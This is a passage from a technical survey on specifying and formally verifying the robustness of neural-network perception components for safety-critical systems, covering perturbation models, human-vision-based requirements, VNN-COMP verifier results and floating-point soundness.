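The programs that compute certificates can also be wrong. Tobler and colleagues found flaws in the reference implementation of the Leino team's abstaining networks. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42 per cent of the test digits at a radius of 1.58, although an attack found many adversarial examples within that distance. One general risk is that the usual algorithm for estimating a layer's limit approaches the true value from below. If it stops early, L is too small and the certified radius is too large. Methods that approach from above avoid this error.

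## Which input changes robustness should cover

None of the four definitions of robustness specifies which changes to an input should leave the output unchanged. Engineers decide this by choosing a distance measure and a radius ε. If they choose badly, the set of inputs within ε can include images that should get a different output, and it can exclude the fog, glare and camera movement that a vehicle encounters in use.

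### When the right answer changes inside the ball

Classification robustness requires the network to give every input in the ball the correct label of the centre, x̂. That label may be wrong for other inputs in the ball. If c(x) is the correct label of x, there are two different conditions on every x with ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε:

- constant label: label(x) = c(x̂)
- correct label: label(x) = c(x)

The example network gives label A throughout the ball around (1, 0.5) with ε = 0.4. Suppose that A is correct only when x2 is at least 0.3, and B is correct below that. The ball reaches down to x2 = 0.1, so the network is wrong for every x2 between 0.1 and 0.3, which is a quarter of the ball. The robustness proof is still valid, and it guarantees these errors. With ε = 0.2, the ball stops at x2 = 0.3, so A is correct throughout it. A safe radius therefore can't exceed the distance to the nearest input with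 a different correct label, but calculating that distance requires a specification of the correct labels, which perception networks lack.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested whether this happens in networks made robust. They looked for small alterations to handwritten digits that change the correct label but not the network's. Their program took a digit, found the most similar training picture of a different digit, and altered the first to resemble the second while staying inside the ball. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. At ε = 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, at least 70 per cent of them agreed on a new label for 37 of the 100 automatic alterations and for 88 per cent of the handmade ones.

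One of the networks was proven to keep the correct label of at least 87 per cent of test digits throughout a ball of this size. It gave 96 of the 100 automatically altered digits their original label, but matched the human labels on only 63 of them and on 12 per cent of the handmade ones. The proof is valid, but it defines a correct answer as one that matches the digit's label before the alteration.

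Robustness training made this kind of error more common. Of 100 automatic alterations at ε = 0.3, 21 changed people's answers. An ordinary network gave the new answer on 33 per cent of those 21, and an adversarially trained network on none. The sample was small, but in a series of networks trained at increasing radii, those trained at larger radii also made more of these errors.

Ordinary networks have the same fault to a lesser degree. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) found in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that these networks ignore many changes that matter to the task and react to changes that don't. They partly blame the standard training loss, which doesn't push a network to use all the relevant features.

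Test accuracy does not reveal the problem because the digits in the data set are centred and straightened, so ambiguous shapes between a 3 and a 5 hardly occur. A network can do well with a crude feature such as the number of bright pixels, which is a fairly good sign of an 8 there. Tramèr and colleagues trained further networks on rotated and shifted digits. These networks agreed with people more often, but those trained at large radii still did worse than an ordinary network.

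A better measure of distance would solve the problem only if it placed all pictures with the same correct label closer together than pictures with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as the original task. Anyone who had it could label a new picture without the network, by copying the label of the nearest labelled picture.

Tramèr and colleagues experimented only on handwritten digits, where robust networks tolerate unusually large changes. Certified radii for photographs are much smaller, so over-insensitivity caused by robustness training is a less immediate danger there, though it could become more pressing as training improves. In one of the paper's examples, replacing a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple changes the image by the same Euclidean distance as adding noise that people can't see.

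### Brightness, blur and rotation

A ball also fits physical changes poorly. If a camera moves so that a black-and-white sign shifts by one pixel, some pixels at the sign's edges turn from black to white. In the maximum norm this is a change of 1, the largest possible. A ball large enough to include the shifted sign therefore includes every possible picture, and no useful classifier is robust over all of them.

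Engineers can instead describe the change itself. Let T(x̂, θ) be the picture that results from applying a change with parameters θ, such as an angle or a brightness. The requirement becomes

label(T(x̂, θ)) = label(x̂) for every θ in Θ

where Θ is the permitted range. The formulas for common changes are short:

| Change | New value of pixel p | Permitted range |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | xₚ + b | b from −β to β |
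| Contrast | μ + c × (xₚ − μ) | c from 1 − γ to 1 + γ |
| Blur | Σ_q k_σ(q) × xₚ₊q | σ from 0 to a maximum width |
| Rotation | Value of the original picture at the point that rotates to p | Angle from −φ to φ |

Here μ is a fixed average brightness, and the weights k_σ(q) add up to 1 and spread over more neighbouring pixels as σ grows. Rotation usually also requires interpolation, because the original point tends to fall between pixels.

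These sets contain far fewer pictures than a ball does, but they can extend much further. In the example network, multiplying both inputs by a positive number c multiplies y by c and never changes the label. So the label of (1, 0.5) stays the same for every c from 0.1 to 1.9, even though x1 moves by up to 0.9. In a ball around the same point, robustness fails at a radius of 0.5.

In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) tested how robust a prototype Airbus network was to changes in noise, brightness and contrast. The network, which was 85.3 per cent accurate, sorts small greyscale images taken from a taxiing aircraft into aircraft, vehicles, people and empty scenes. To check brightness with an existing verifier, the team added one input, b, connected it to every pixel with a weight of 1, and let only b vary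 while the original pixels stayed fixed.

They report that the network is considerably more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast, and find this reassuring because lighting is hard to predict. But the direction of this result follows from the definitions. Changing every pixel by the same amount b is one of the changes that a noise ball of radius b allows, so a network can't be less robust to brightness than to noise of the same size. The same holds for contrast with the paper's value of μ, so only the size of the gap is informative about the network.

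### Camera movement in aviation

Camera movement is harder to express because a change of viewpoint distorts the picture. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, solve this for flat objects such as runways, road markings and traffic signs. The engineers come from the aircraft maker Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence. For a flat surface, a single matrix converts positions in the first picture into positions in the second:

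H = K (R − t nᵀ / d) K⁻¹

R and t are the camera's rotation and displacement, n and d are the direction and distance of the surface, and K contains the focal length and image centre. The method calculates how each pixel changes as the camera moves, puts linear bounds on that change, and passes the bounds to a verifier.

They tested networks from a verification competition on 100 pictures per data set. The table gives the percentage of pictures for which the verifier proved that the network's correct answer stays the same:

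| Rotation of up to 5° | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (tilting sideways) | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch (up and down) | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw (left and right) | 25 | 7 | 0 |

The traffic-sign networks also scored zero for every displacement of up to a metre. But 178 of the traffic-sign checks timed out, so a missing proof does not always mean that a harmful camera movement exists.

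The team then checked a network that detects whether the runway is visible, which could help pilots decide whether to abandon a landing. They proved that its correct answer would not change on 16 per cent of test pictures for camera displacements of 10 centimetres, and on 1 per cent for rotations of 1 degree. A classifier can therefore be very far from guaranteed robustness to ordinary camera movement, even with only two possible answers. The network's developers had not trained it for robustness, so these figures don't show what such training could achieve.

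Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, studied a landing system at Airbus that estimates the aircraft's position. A neural network finds the four corners of the runway in the camera picture, and a geometric solver calculates the position from them. Their requirement limits the worst error over a range of roll angles and contrasts:

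max over θ in Θ of ‖estimated position(θ) − true position‖ ≤ 1,000 m

This requirement avoids the problem of the correct output changing when the input does. Rolling an aircraft doesn't change its position, so the correct output is known for every roll angle θ.

A systematic search that varied roll by up to 10 degrees and contrast between 0.7 and 1.4 times normal took at most two seconds per picture to push the median error past 1,000 metres. Within about 2,600 metres of the runway, allowing around 15 degrees of roll made the system fail on more than 90 per cent of pictures, while further away it took around 30 degrees. Theau and Ducoffe associate roll of 10 to 15 degrees with heavy turbulence and tight manoeuvres, and say that airliners rarely exceed 30 degrees.

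The limit of 1,000 metres is generous for an aircraft that close to the runway, so a system that meets it may still be far too inaccurate for landing. But when the system doesn't detect the runway, the study counts it as an error of 5,000 metres, so some of the failures may be cases where the system gave no position. The aircraft's other systems can handle a missing position more easily than a wrong one.

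The results also depended on the search method. An attack that follows the gradient, the standard way to test robustness to pixel changes, stalled at a median error of about 500 metres and did worse than random sampling. An engineer who relied on it would have overestimated the system's robustness. Even the better search doesn't prove the system safe where it finds no failure. Its theoretical guarantee holds only as the amount of searching approaches infinity, and it assumes that the error changes gradually, but the error jumps when the system misses the runway.

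### Changes learned from data

Nobody has a short formula for what rain does to a camera picture. It changes reflections, hides some objects and puts drops on the lens. The National Academies point out that real changes such as weather often can't be described as a set of simple image perturbations, and suggest learning them with generative models, networks that produce pictures. Suppose G turns a clear picture x̂ and a short list of numbers z into a rainy version, with z controlling the rain. The requirement is then

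label(G(x̂, z)) = label(x̂) for every z with ‖z‖ ≤ r

A verifier can treat G and the classifier as one larger network and search over z instead of pixels. Durand and colleagues describe a method by Hanspal and Lomuscio that does this to verify complex three-dimensional changes in a learned space. They call the method very efficient but object that it modifies the network under test. Research continues in aviation and robotics, for example in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026).

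Such a proof covers only the pictures that G can produce. If G has never learned from pictures with drops on the lens, the proof does not cover them. Coverage in a learned space has the same weakness. Engineers also have to choose r so that the rain never hides the pedestrian completely, because a change that does so should alter the network's answer.

### Distribution shift

A component can also become less safe when the mix of pictures changes, even if no individual picture does. Suppose a network misses 1 per cent of pedestrians by day and 10 per cent on rainy nights. If rainy nights account for 5 per cent of its pictures, it misses 1.45 per cent overall. In a city where they account for 30 per cent, it misses 3.7 per cent.

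This is a distribution shift, a difference between the inputs in testing and the inputs in use. The National Academies propose dividing a task into scenarios, estimating the harm that could occur in each, and keeping the risk acceptable over a whole range of possible mixes. If Q(s) is the share of scenario s, the requirement can be written as

Σₛ Q(s) × error rate(s) × harm(s) ≤ tolerance for every mix Q in a stated set

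Unlike the other requirements, this one concerns correct answers from the start, and it gives more weight to dangerous errors. But it needs a reliable error rate for each scenario, and the sum omits any scenario missing from the list. The National Academies add that a single model that satisfies every mix may be extremely conservative and perform poorly. They suggest research on systems that adapt to conditions or switch between models.

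### Robustness for most nearby inputs

All the requirements for individual pictures so far fail if a single permitted change alters the answer, however unlikely that change is. Probabilistic robustness tolerates a small share of failures. For a ball around one input, it requires

Pr(label(x) = label(x̂)) ≥ 1 − p

where x is a random input from the ball. In the example network, the ball around (1, 0.1) with ε = 0.2 runs from x2 = −0.1 to 0.3, and the label is A wherever x2 is positive. If all inputs in the ball are equally likely, the probability is 0.75. The network therefore satisfies the requirement for p = 0.25 but not for p = 0.1.

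Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a global version. They argue that worst-case definitions are too strong when nobody is attacking the system, since it may not matter if a network fails on an input that almost never occurs. They also consider local robustness too weak, because it covers only the inputs that someone selected. Their version draws two inputs x and x′ from the distribution D of inputs in use:

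Pr(‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖, given that ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − p

This is Lipschitz robustness for most pairs of nearby inputs. The paper presents an algorithm to check it but no experiments.

The input distribution D is usually unknown for camera images. Mangal, Nori and Orso suggest using a standard distribution in that case, but the result then applies to that distribution rather than to the images a camera records on the road. Two independently chosen images are also almost never within a small ε of each other, so the probability depends on pairs that rarely occur.

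The tolerated share p has to be very small for a component that runs continuously. If a camera takes 30 pictures a second, a failure rate of one in 10,000 means about ten failures an hour. Probabilistic robustness also gives little protection against an attacker, who would choose the rare inputs that cause failures. The experiments by Casadio and colleagues showed that random inputs rarely hit such failures.

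### Requirements based on human vision

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, set the range of permitted image changes by testing people. They argue that if a change doesn't stop people from doing the task, it shouldn't stop the network either. This allows much larger changes than a small ball around the original image does, including frost and heavy blur.

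They first needed a common scale, because the same setting can have opposite effects. Brightening a dark picture makes objects easier to see, while brightening a bright one makes them harder to see. Their measure of visual change, Δᵥ, is 0 if people can't see the change or if it improves the picture. Otherwise,

Δᵥ = 1 − VIF

where VIF (visual information fidelity) is an existing score for how much of a picture's visual information survives, with 1 for a perfect copy. They then defined two requirements:

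- Correctness-preservation: the network's accuracy on altered pictures with Δᵥ ≤ t_c is at least its accuracy on the originals.
- Prediction-preservation: the network keeps its label on altered pictures with Δᵥ ≤ t_p at least as often as it does on barely altered ones.

The second requirement is easier to test because it needs no correct labels. Experiments with people supply the limits t_c and t_p. Hu and colleagues used a checklist of hazards in computer vision to choose eight kinds of change, and applied each to 1,000 photographs. About 2,000 people took part online. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern, and five people judged whether it contained a car. The team then sorted the pictures by Δᵥ and found the point where people's accuracy, or their agreement with the answers for the original pictures, fell significantly.

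| Change | t_c | t_p |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

People could recognise cars through blur that removed nearly all the information VIF measures, but they tolerated much less colour jitter. These limits apply only to similar pictures and the same task. For the small, coarse pictures in CIFAR-10, the limit for frost was 0.61.

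None of 13 image classifiers met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence, though some fell much further short than others. Gaussian noise lowered ResNet50's accuracy at recognising cars only from 99.5 to 99.1 per cent. A change in contrast lowered the accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network from 99.4 to 91.3 per cent.

The pass rule is partly responsible for the uniform result. If Δm is the fall in accuracy and σ the standard deviation of its estimate, a network passes when

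Δm + 1.645 × σ ≤ 0

For ResNet50 with noise, Δm was 0.0045 and σ was 0.0061, which gives a failing score of about 0.015. A network with the same σ would score 0.010 and also fail even if its accuracy didn't drop at all, so the estimated drops are more informative than the verdicts.

The tests revealed weaknesses that an existing benchmark had missed. One network ranked first of seven on the benchmark's compressed images but fifth for correctness-preservation. Another ranked second for correctness-preservation but last for prediction-preservation, so its accuracy held up fairly well even though its answers changed often.

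Correctness-preservation is a weak requirement for a network that is inaccurate to begin with. In the paper's illustration, ResNet50 labels one of three original pictures correctly and two of six brightened ones. Both accuracies are 33 per cent, so the network passes. The requirement also applies to average accuracy, so it permits failures on particular pictures that people find easy. A safety engineer would have to set a minimum accuracy and examine dangerous errors separately.

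*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a later study from the same group, covered 14 kinds of change over the full range from the original picture to complete distortion. It found a larger gap in robustness between networks and people than earlier benchmarks had shown. Some kinds of change had similar effects on people, which could reduce the number of experiments needed.

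Railway researchers are applying the same idea to driverless trains. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025) discusses measures of how well drivers detect obstacles, including the distance to the obstacle at detection and the driver's reaction time. These measures relate more directly to safety than recognizing a car in a fifth of a second does, because the detection distance can be compared with the train's stopping distance.

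### Whether local robustness is worth verifying

Some safety engineers think research on small perturbations has addressed the wrong problem. TIGARS, a British and Japanese project on the safety of autonomous road vehicles, examined local robustness under the name "pointwise robustness". In the project's report, *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) conclude that such research is "not a priority for real time critical systems".

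Bloomfield and colleagues criticize local robustness for several reasons. The radius is arbitrary, and pictures at the same distance from an original can look almost identical to it or completely different. Nobody can list all the future inputs around which the property should hold. The usual justification also assumes an attacker who must keep the alteration invisible, but someone who wants to fool a car can cover a stop sign. Most importantly for certification, they can't identify any claim in a vehicle's safety argument that local robustness would support. They recommend developing new specifications for machine learning, and expect this to be easier for planning than for vision.

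The National Academies accept that robustness to small perturbations is useful against malicious attacks. But they say other properties may matter more for safety, because most applications are more likely to encounter changes such as bad weather.

In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) defend research on certified ℓp robustness. They acknowledge the common objection that an ℓp ball is too strict, because it lets attackers change every pixel, and also too lenient, because it excludes larger changes. They still regard robustness within a small ball as a minimum requirement, because a network that fails on invisible changes is unlikely to cope reliably with visible ones.

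This defence works best when a network fails the test. If two pictures look identical to people but get different labels, at least one label is wrong, and an engineer can show this without a definition of a pedestrian, a model of rain or 2,000 volunteers. The test needs only a picture and a radius small enough that the right answer can't change. Passing it is much weaker evidence, because the network may give the same wrong label to every picture within that radius.

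Mangal, Leino and colleagues also partly answer the objection about future inputs. A system can check each input as it arrives and abstain if the check fails, as the networks by Leino and colleagues do. This removes the need to predict the inputs, though it doesn't make the answers correct. Mangal, Leino and colleagues also cite analyses of camera-guided systems in which a more robust perception network made the whole system provably safer, which would give local robustness a place in the safety argument.

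Small perturbations matter more where attackers can control the input digitally. In one example, a recording sounds to people like "What is the time?", but a speech recogniser transcribes it as an instruction to cancel a meeting. The attacker benefits from keeping the change unnoticeable. A certificate rules out every attack within its radius, including ones nobody has invented yet, but it doesn't rule out larger changes. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness and security, concludes that certification is still far from ready for widespread use as a defence.

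## Sound and complete verifiers

A robustness property covers infinitely many inputs, so no number of tests can prove it. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network has a given property or find a counterexample. Verifiers can now prove or disprove many properties of networks with millions of weights. But some checks run out of time, and a valid proof may apply to a slightly different network or property from the one that matters.

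Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Completeness here is a property of the verifier and is separate from whether the requirements or the data leave something out.

Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound. A program that searches for a counterexample and answers "true" if it finds none is complete, because a true property has no counterexamples. Its "true" answers aren't proof, however, since the search may have missed a counterexample. Under Brau and colleagues' definition, a complete verifier must instead produce a counterexample whenever the network isn't robust. A tool that is sound and complete by both definitions settles every question, given enough time.

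### Bounds for the example network

The example network computes y = h1 − h2, with h1 = max(0, x1 + x2) and h2 = max(0, x1 − x2), and gives label A if y is positive. Suppose a verifier has to prove that the label is A throughout the ball around (1, 0.5) with ε = 0.4. The simplest sound method is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range and works through the network layer by layer:

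```
x1      in [ 0.6, 1.4]
x2      in [ 0.1, 0.9]
x1 + x2 in [ 0.7, 2.3]   so h1 in [0.7, 2.3]
x1 - x2 in [-0.3, 1.3]   so h2 in [0,   1.3]
y       in [0.7 - 1.3, 2.3 - 0] = [-0.6, 2.3]
```

The true range of y is 0.2 to 1.8, so the computed range is correct but too wide. Because it includes negative values, the method is inconclusive. The lower limit of −0.6 combines h1 = 0.7, which requires x1 = 0.6, with h2 = 1.3, which requires x1 = 1.4. No input can meet both requirements, but interval arithmetic doesn't track that h1 and h2 depend on the same x1.

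For small ε, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 1 − 4ε, so the method succeeds only for ε below 0.25, although the true radius is 0.5. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz bounds also gave 0.25. Both methods underestimate the radius because they combine worst cases that can't occur together.

Splitting the problem into cases removes the error. The neuron h1 is active throughout the ball, because x1 + x2 is at least 0.7. The neuron h2 may be active or inactive:

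- If h2 is active, y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2 × x2, which is at least 0.2.
- If h2 is inactive, y = x1 + x2, which is at least 0.7.

Since y is positive in both cases, the property holds. The same two cases prove it for every ε below 0.5, so splitting finds the exact radius.

Most leading tools use a method between these two, which bounds each neuron with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. Here x1 − x2 lies between −0.3 and 1.3. Over that range, h2 never rises above the line through its two end points:

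h2 ≤ 0.8125 × (x1 − x2) + 0.24375

Substituting this into y gives

y ≥ 0.1875 × x1 + 1.8125 × x2 − 0.24375

which is at least 0.05 in the ball. This proves the property without any splitting, because the formula still contains x1 and x2. For ε above about 0.417 the line is too loose, and the verifier has to split after all.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines cheap bounds with splitting. A typical verifier works as follows:

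1. Compute a sound bound on the output for the current case.
2. If the bound rules out a violation, close the case.
3. Otherwise, search the case for a counterexample. If the search finds one, the property is false.
4. If it doesn't, split the case in two and return to step 1 with each half.

A verifier can split on a neuron, as in the example, or on an input. Cutting the range of x1 into five equal pieces would let plain interval arithmetic prove the example property, with y at least 0.04 in each piece. Input splitting suits networks with few inputs. Cutting five inputs into five pieces each gives 3,125 boxes, but doing the same for a 784-pixel picture is infeasible. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a French tool, PyRAT, that splits inputs for small problems and neurons for large ReLU networks.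 The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, adjusts the slopes of its lines to tighten the bounds and runs much of the computation on a graphics processor.

Splitting on neurons always finishes for a ReLU network, because linear programming can decide each case once the verifier has fixed every neuron as active or inactive. But n undecided neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ when n is 300.

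### Why exact verification is hard

Good bounds settle most cases early, but no known method avoids exponential growth on every network. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. Wurm places robustness checks in the complementary class, co-NP, because the task is to decide that no counterexample exists. One way to show the difficulty is to encode 3-SAT, a well-known hard problem, as a network.

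A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "p or not q or r", and the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy all of them. Let each variable be an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true. One ReLU neuron can then detect whether this clause fails:

max(0, q − p − r)

For inputs of 0 or 1, the neuron outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. If the first output of the network is 1 minus the sum of all these neurons, it equals 1 exactly when every clause is true. The second output rules out values between 0 and 1 by adding up, over all the variables,

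max(0, p) − max(0, 2p − 1)

which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The 3-SAT problem therefore has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would also be a fast solver for every 3-SAT problem, and nobody knows of one.

The competition uses 100 networks built on this principle, with up to 100 variables, because their correct answers are known in advance. Four tools got all 100 right. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many individual problems are easy.

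### What a timeout means

In practice every verifier has a time limit. A complete tool that reaches the limit returns neither a proof nor a counterexample, so it gives the engineer no more information than an incomplete tool that returns "unknown".

Ladner and colleagues report how often α,β-CROWN timed out on image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per check, it timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 robustness checks, or 5 per cent. It proved that one CIFAR-10 network kept the correct label on 66.0 per cent of test pictures, and timed out on another 6.6 per cent. For a wider version of the network, it proved this for 60.3 per cent and timed out on 14.3 per cent. The true figure could be from 66 to 73 per cent for the first network and from 60 to 75 per cent for the second, so the results don't establish which is more robust.

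An engineer has to count a timeout as unproven. Counting it as a pass because the tool found no counterexample would make a sound verifier as unsound as the search described above. Brau and colleagues also consider complete verification too slow for a system that has to check each input as it arrives. They recommend networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit instead.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools on rented cloud computers of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The competition is growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 sets of problems, and in 2026 there were 13 tools and 30 sets.

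In the main track of 2026, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94 per cent. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. A deliberately simple tool, which runs one attack and then computes linear bounds without splitting, settled 46 per cent. The winner's results varied widely between sets:

| Task | Parameters per network | Problems | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
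| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| Photographs, VGGNet16 | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| Photographs, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% |
| Small pictures in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Traffic signs, binarised networks | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 80% |
| Small pictures, vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |

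The winner's overall share of 94 per cent depends heavily on which problems the organisers include, so it is not the chance that a tool will settle an engineer's next property. Nearly a third of the problems concern sentence classifiers with a single hidden layer, and without these the winner's share falls to 91 per cent. The CIFAR-100 and transformer sets are harder than a random sample would be, because their proposers removed pictures that a basic method could already verify.

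The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGGNet16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, but some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. On the traffic signs, the tools found counterexamples but could not prove robustness for any picture.

### Whether the verifiers themselves are sound

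Verifiers are large programs and can have bugs, so a tool that is sound in theory may still report a false property as true. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 wrong answers in the main track, and the winner had one. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Most of the worst performer's 955 errors were probably missing or invalid counterexamples, since its developer reports a late bug that corrupted them.

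False proofs are harder to catch because the organisers usually don't know the right answer. When tools disagree, the organisers ask for a counterexample, and if no tool finds one, a false proof earns full points. On the vision transformer set, the tool ACT reported all 200 properties as true, while the winner could prove only 123. ACT may have been better at this task, but it gave wrong answers on two other sets. The proposers had also removed nearly all images with known counterexamples from the vision transformer set, so false proofs there are unlikely to be caught.

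One set of problems addresses this weakness by including hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks tend to miss. The winner gave its only wrong answer on this set, and NeuralSAT gave eight of its wrong answers there. The runner-up, Vibecheck, made no errors on this set or elsewhere in the main track, although its developers had an AI coding tool, Claude Code, write it over two months. Its clean record on 3,373 problems is encouraging, but this is evidence from testing, and verification is supposed to provide stronger evidence than testing does.

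A better solution is for the verifier to output a proof that a much simpler program can check. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* explains that engineers then need to trust only the checker. The verifier Marabou can produce such proofs, but its own checker uses floating-point numbers, which introduce rounding errors. Another checker uses exact arithmetic but is slower. VNN-COMP's organisers hope to require proofs eventually.

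### Collision avoidance with ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, has a specification that goes beyond robustness. It consists of 45 networks that advise an aircraft how to avoid another one, each with 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. The five inputs describe the encounter, including distance, angles and speeds. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the advisory with the lowest score is chosen.

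A specification was possible because each input is a physical quantity, so requirements don't have to refer to pixels. The engineers who had designed the collision-avoidance software wrote the properties themselves. Property 3 says that if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". For the verifier, this becomes a range for each of the five inputs and one condition on the output:

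for every x in the box, "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score

This is still only a partial specification. A network that always advised a turn towards the other aircraft would satisfy Property 3.

Guy Katz and colleagues introduced the benchmark in 2017 with their verifier, Reluplex. Ladner and colleagues count ten properties, but *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* mentions nine. The first checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In later work, the same group checked four of the properties on all 45 networks. The other six each apply to one network, which makes 186 checks in total.

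In 2026, three tools settled all 186 cases within the limit of 116 seconds per case. They proved that the property holds in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. Each counterexample is a specific encounter in which the network does something its designers had ruled out, and an engineer can examine it or add it to the training data. The competition also included 50 new monotonicity checks on ACAS Xu networks, which test whether an output moves in only one direction as an input rises. Four tools found counterexamples to all 50. Proving the original properties therefore leaves much of the networks' other behaviour unverified.

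### Proofs about real numbers

Nearly all these proofs treat the network as a function of real numbers. The deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so the computer rounds after each step and the result can depend on the order of the steps. For example, (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 gives 1 in the common 64-bit format, but (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ gives 0 because the format can't represent 2⁵³ + 1.

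A neuron adds up many products, and the order of addition depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. On parallel hardware, the order can change from run to run. The standard file format for networks, ONNX, doesn't fix the order, so the file that a verifier checks doesn't fully determine what the deployed network computes.

Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the function the network computes in exact real arithmetic, from practical soundness, which concerns every output the deployed network can produce. They prove that the first doesn't imply the second. They also built networks whose behaviour depends on the precision or order of the calculations, and found that none of the well-known verifiers they tested on these networks was practically sound.

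Rounding errors are usually tiny, so a property proved with enough margin can still hold despite them. In the example, y is at least 0.2 throughout the ball, and rounding can't change it by nearly that much. An engineer could therefore require the verifier to prove that y exceeds some small positive number instead of zero. This doesn't help if someone has designed the network to magnify rounding differences, because its deployed behaviour can then differ from the real-number function by any amount.

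A counterexample that violates the property in real arithmetic may not violate it on the deployed network. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the constraints by no more than a set tolerance. In principle, one tool could prove a property, another could report a counterexample to it, and both could be counted correct. Since 2026, the input has to meet its constraints exactly. If the output misses its constraint by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof.

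Szász and colleagues suggest ways to make a practically sound verifier feasible, though they don't offer one themselves. If the deployed system always performs the same operations in the same order, and the verifier uses that order with the same precision and rounding rules, interval bounds cover the real output. Engineers could also convert the network to integers, which removes the dependence on order but requires different verification methods. A third option is to verify the program code that runs the network, but existing tools don't scale well to code of this size.

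### Proofs of the wrong property

Even with exact arithmetic, the property developers train for, the one they prove and the one they want can all differ. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* attributes this partly to the tools. Training software and verifiers use separate descriptions of the property, and nothing checks that they agree. Verifiers' descriptions can also be hard to read. Robustness around one picture takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines in the first version of the competition's format, so a mistake is easy to overlook. Shared specification languages are meant to solve this.

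A second difference arises because networks work on scaled numbers. A distance of 5,000 feet might enter the network as 0.2. A proof about the whole system then has three steps:

1. The network has a property stated in scaled numbers.
2. Any network with that property, together with the code that scales its inputs and outputs, has the intended property in physical units.
3. Any component with the intended property makes the whole system safe.

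A verifier handles only the first step. If the scaling code uses a different average from the one the engineer assumed, the proof is valid but covers the wrong distances. The range of scaled inputs can also include meaningless values. Developers often encode a yes-or-no input as 0 or 1 but have the verifier check every value in between, because checking the two cases separately takes longer. The verifier may then reject a good network because it fails at 0.97, an input that never occurs.

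Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, had to replace the property they wanted several times. They studied a simulated drone a few centimetres across, modelled on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber. A neural network steers it by shifting its centre of mass, and the drone should glide down along a straight line. If a is its horizontal and b its vertical position, the line is b = −a, and the property they wanted was

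|a(t) + b(t)| ≤ d for every starting state and every time t ≥ t*

so that after some time t* the drone stays within a distance d of the line. Neither of their tools could express this. Marabou can't handle the differential equations that describe the flight, and CORA, which can, doesn't support unlimited time. The team therefore verified the network alone with Marabou and the flight over a limited time with CORA.

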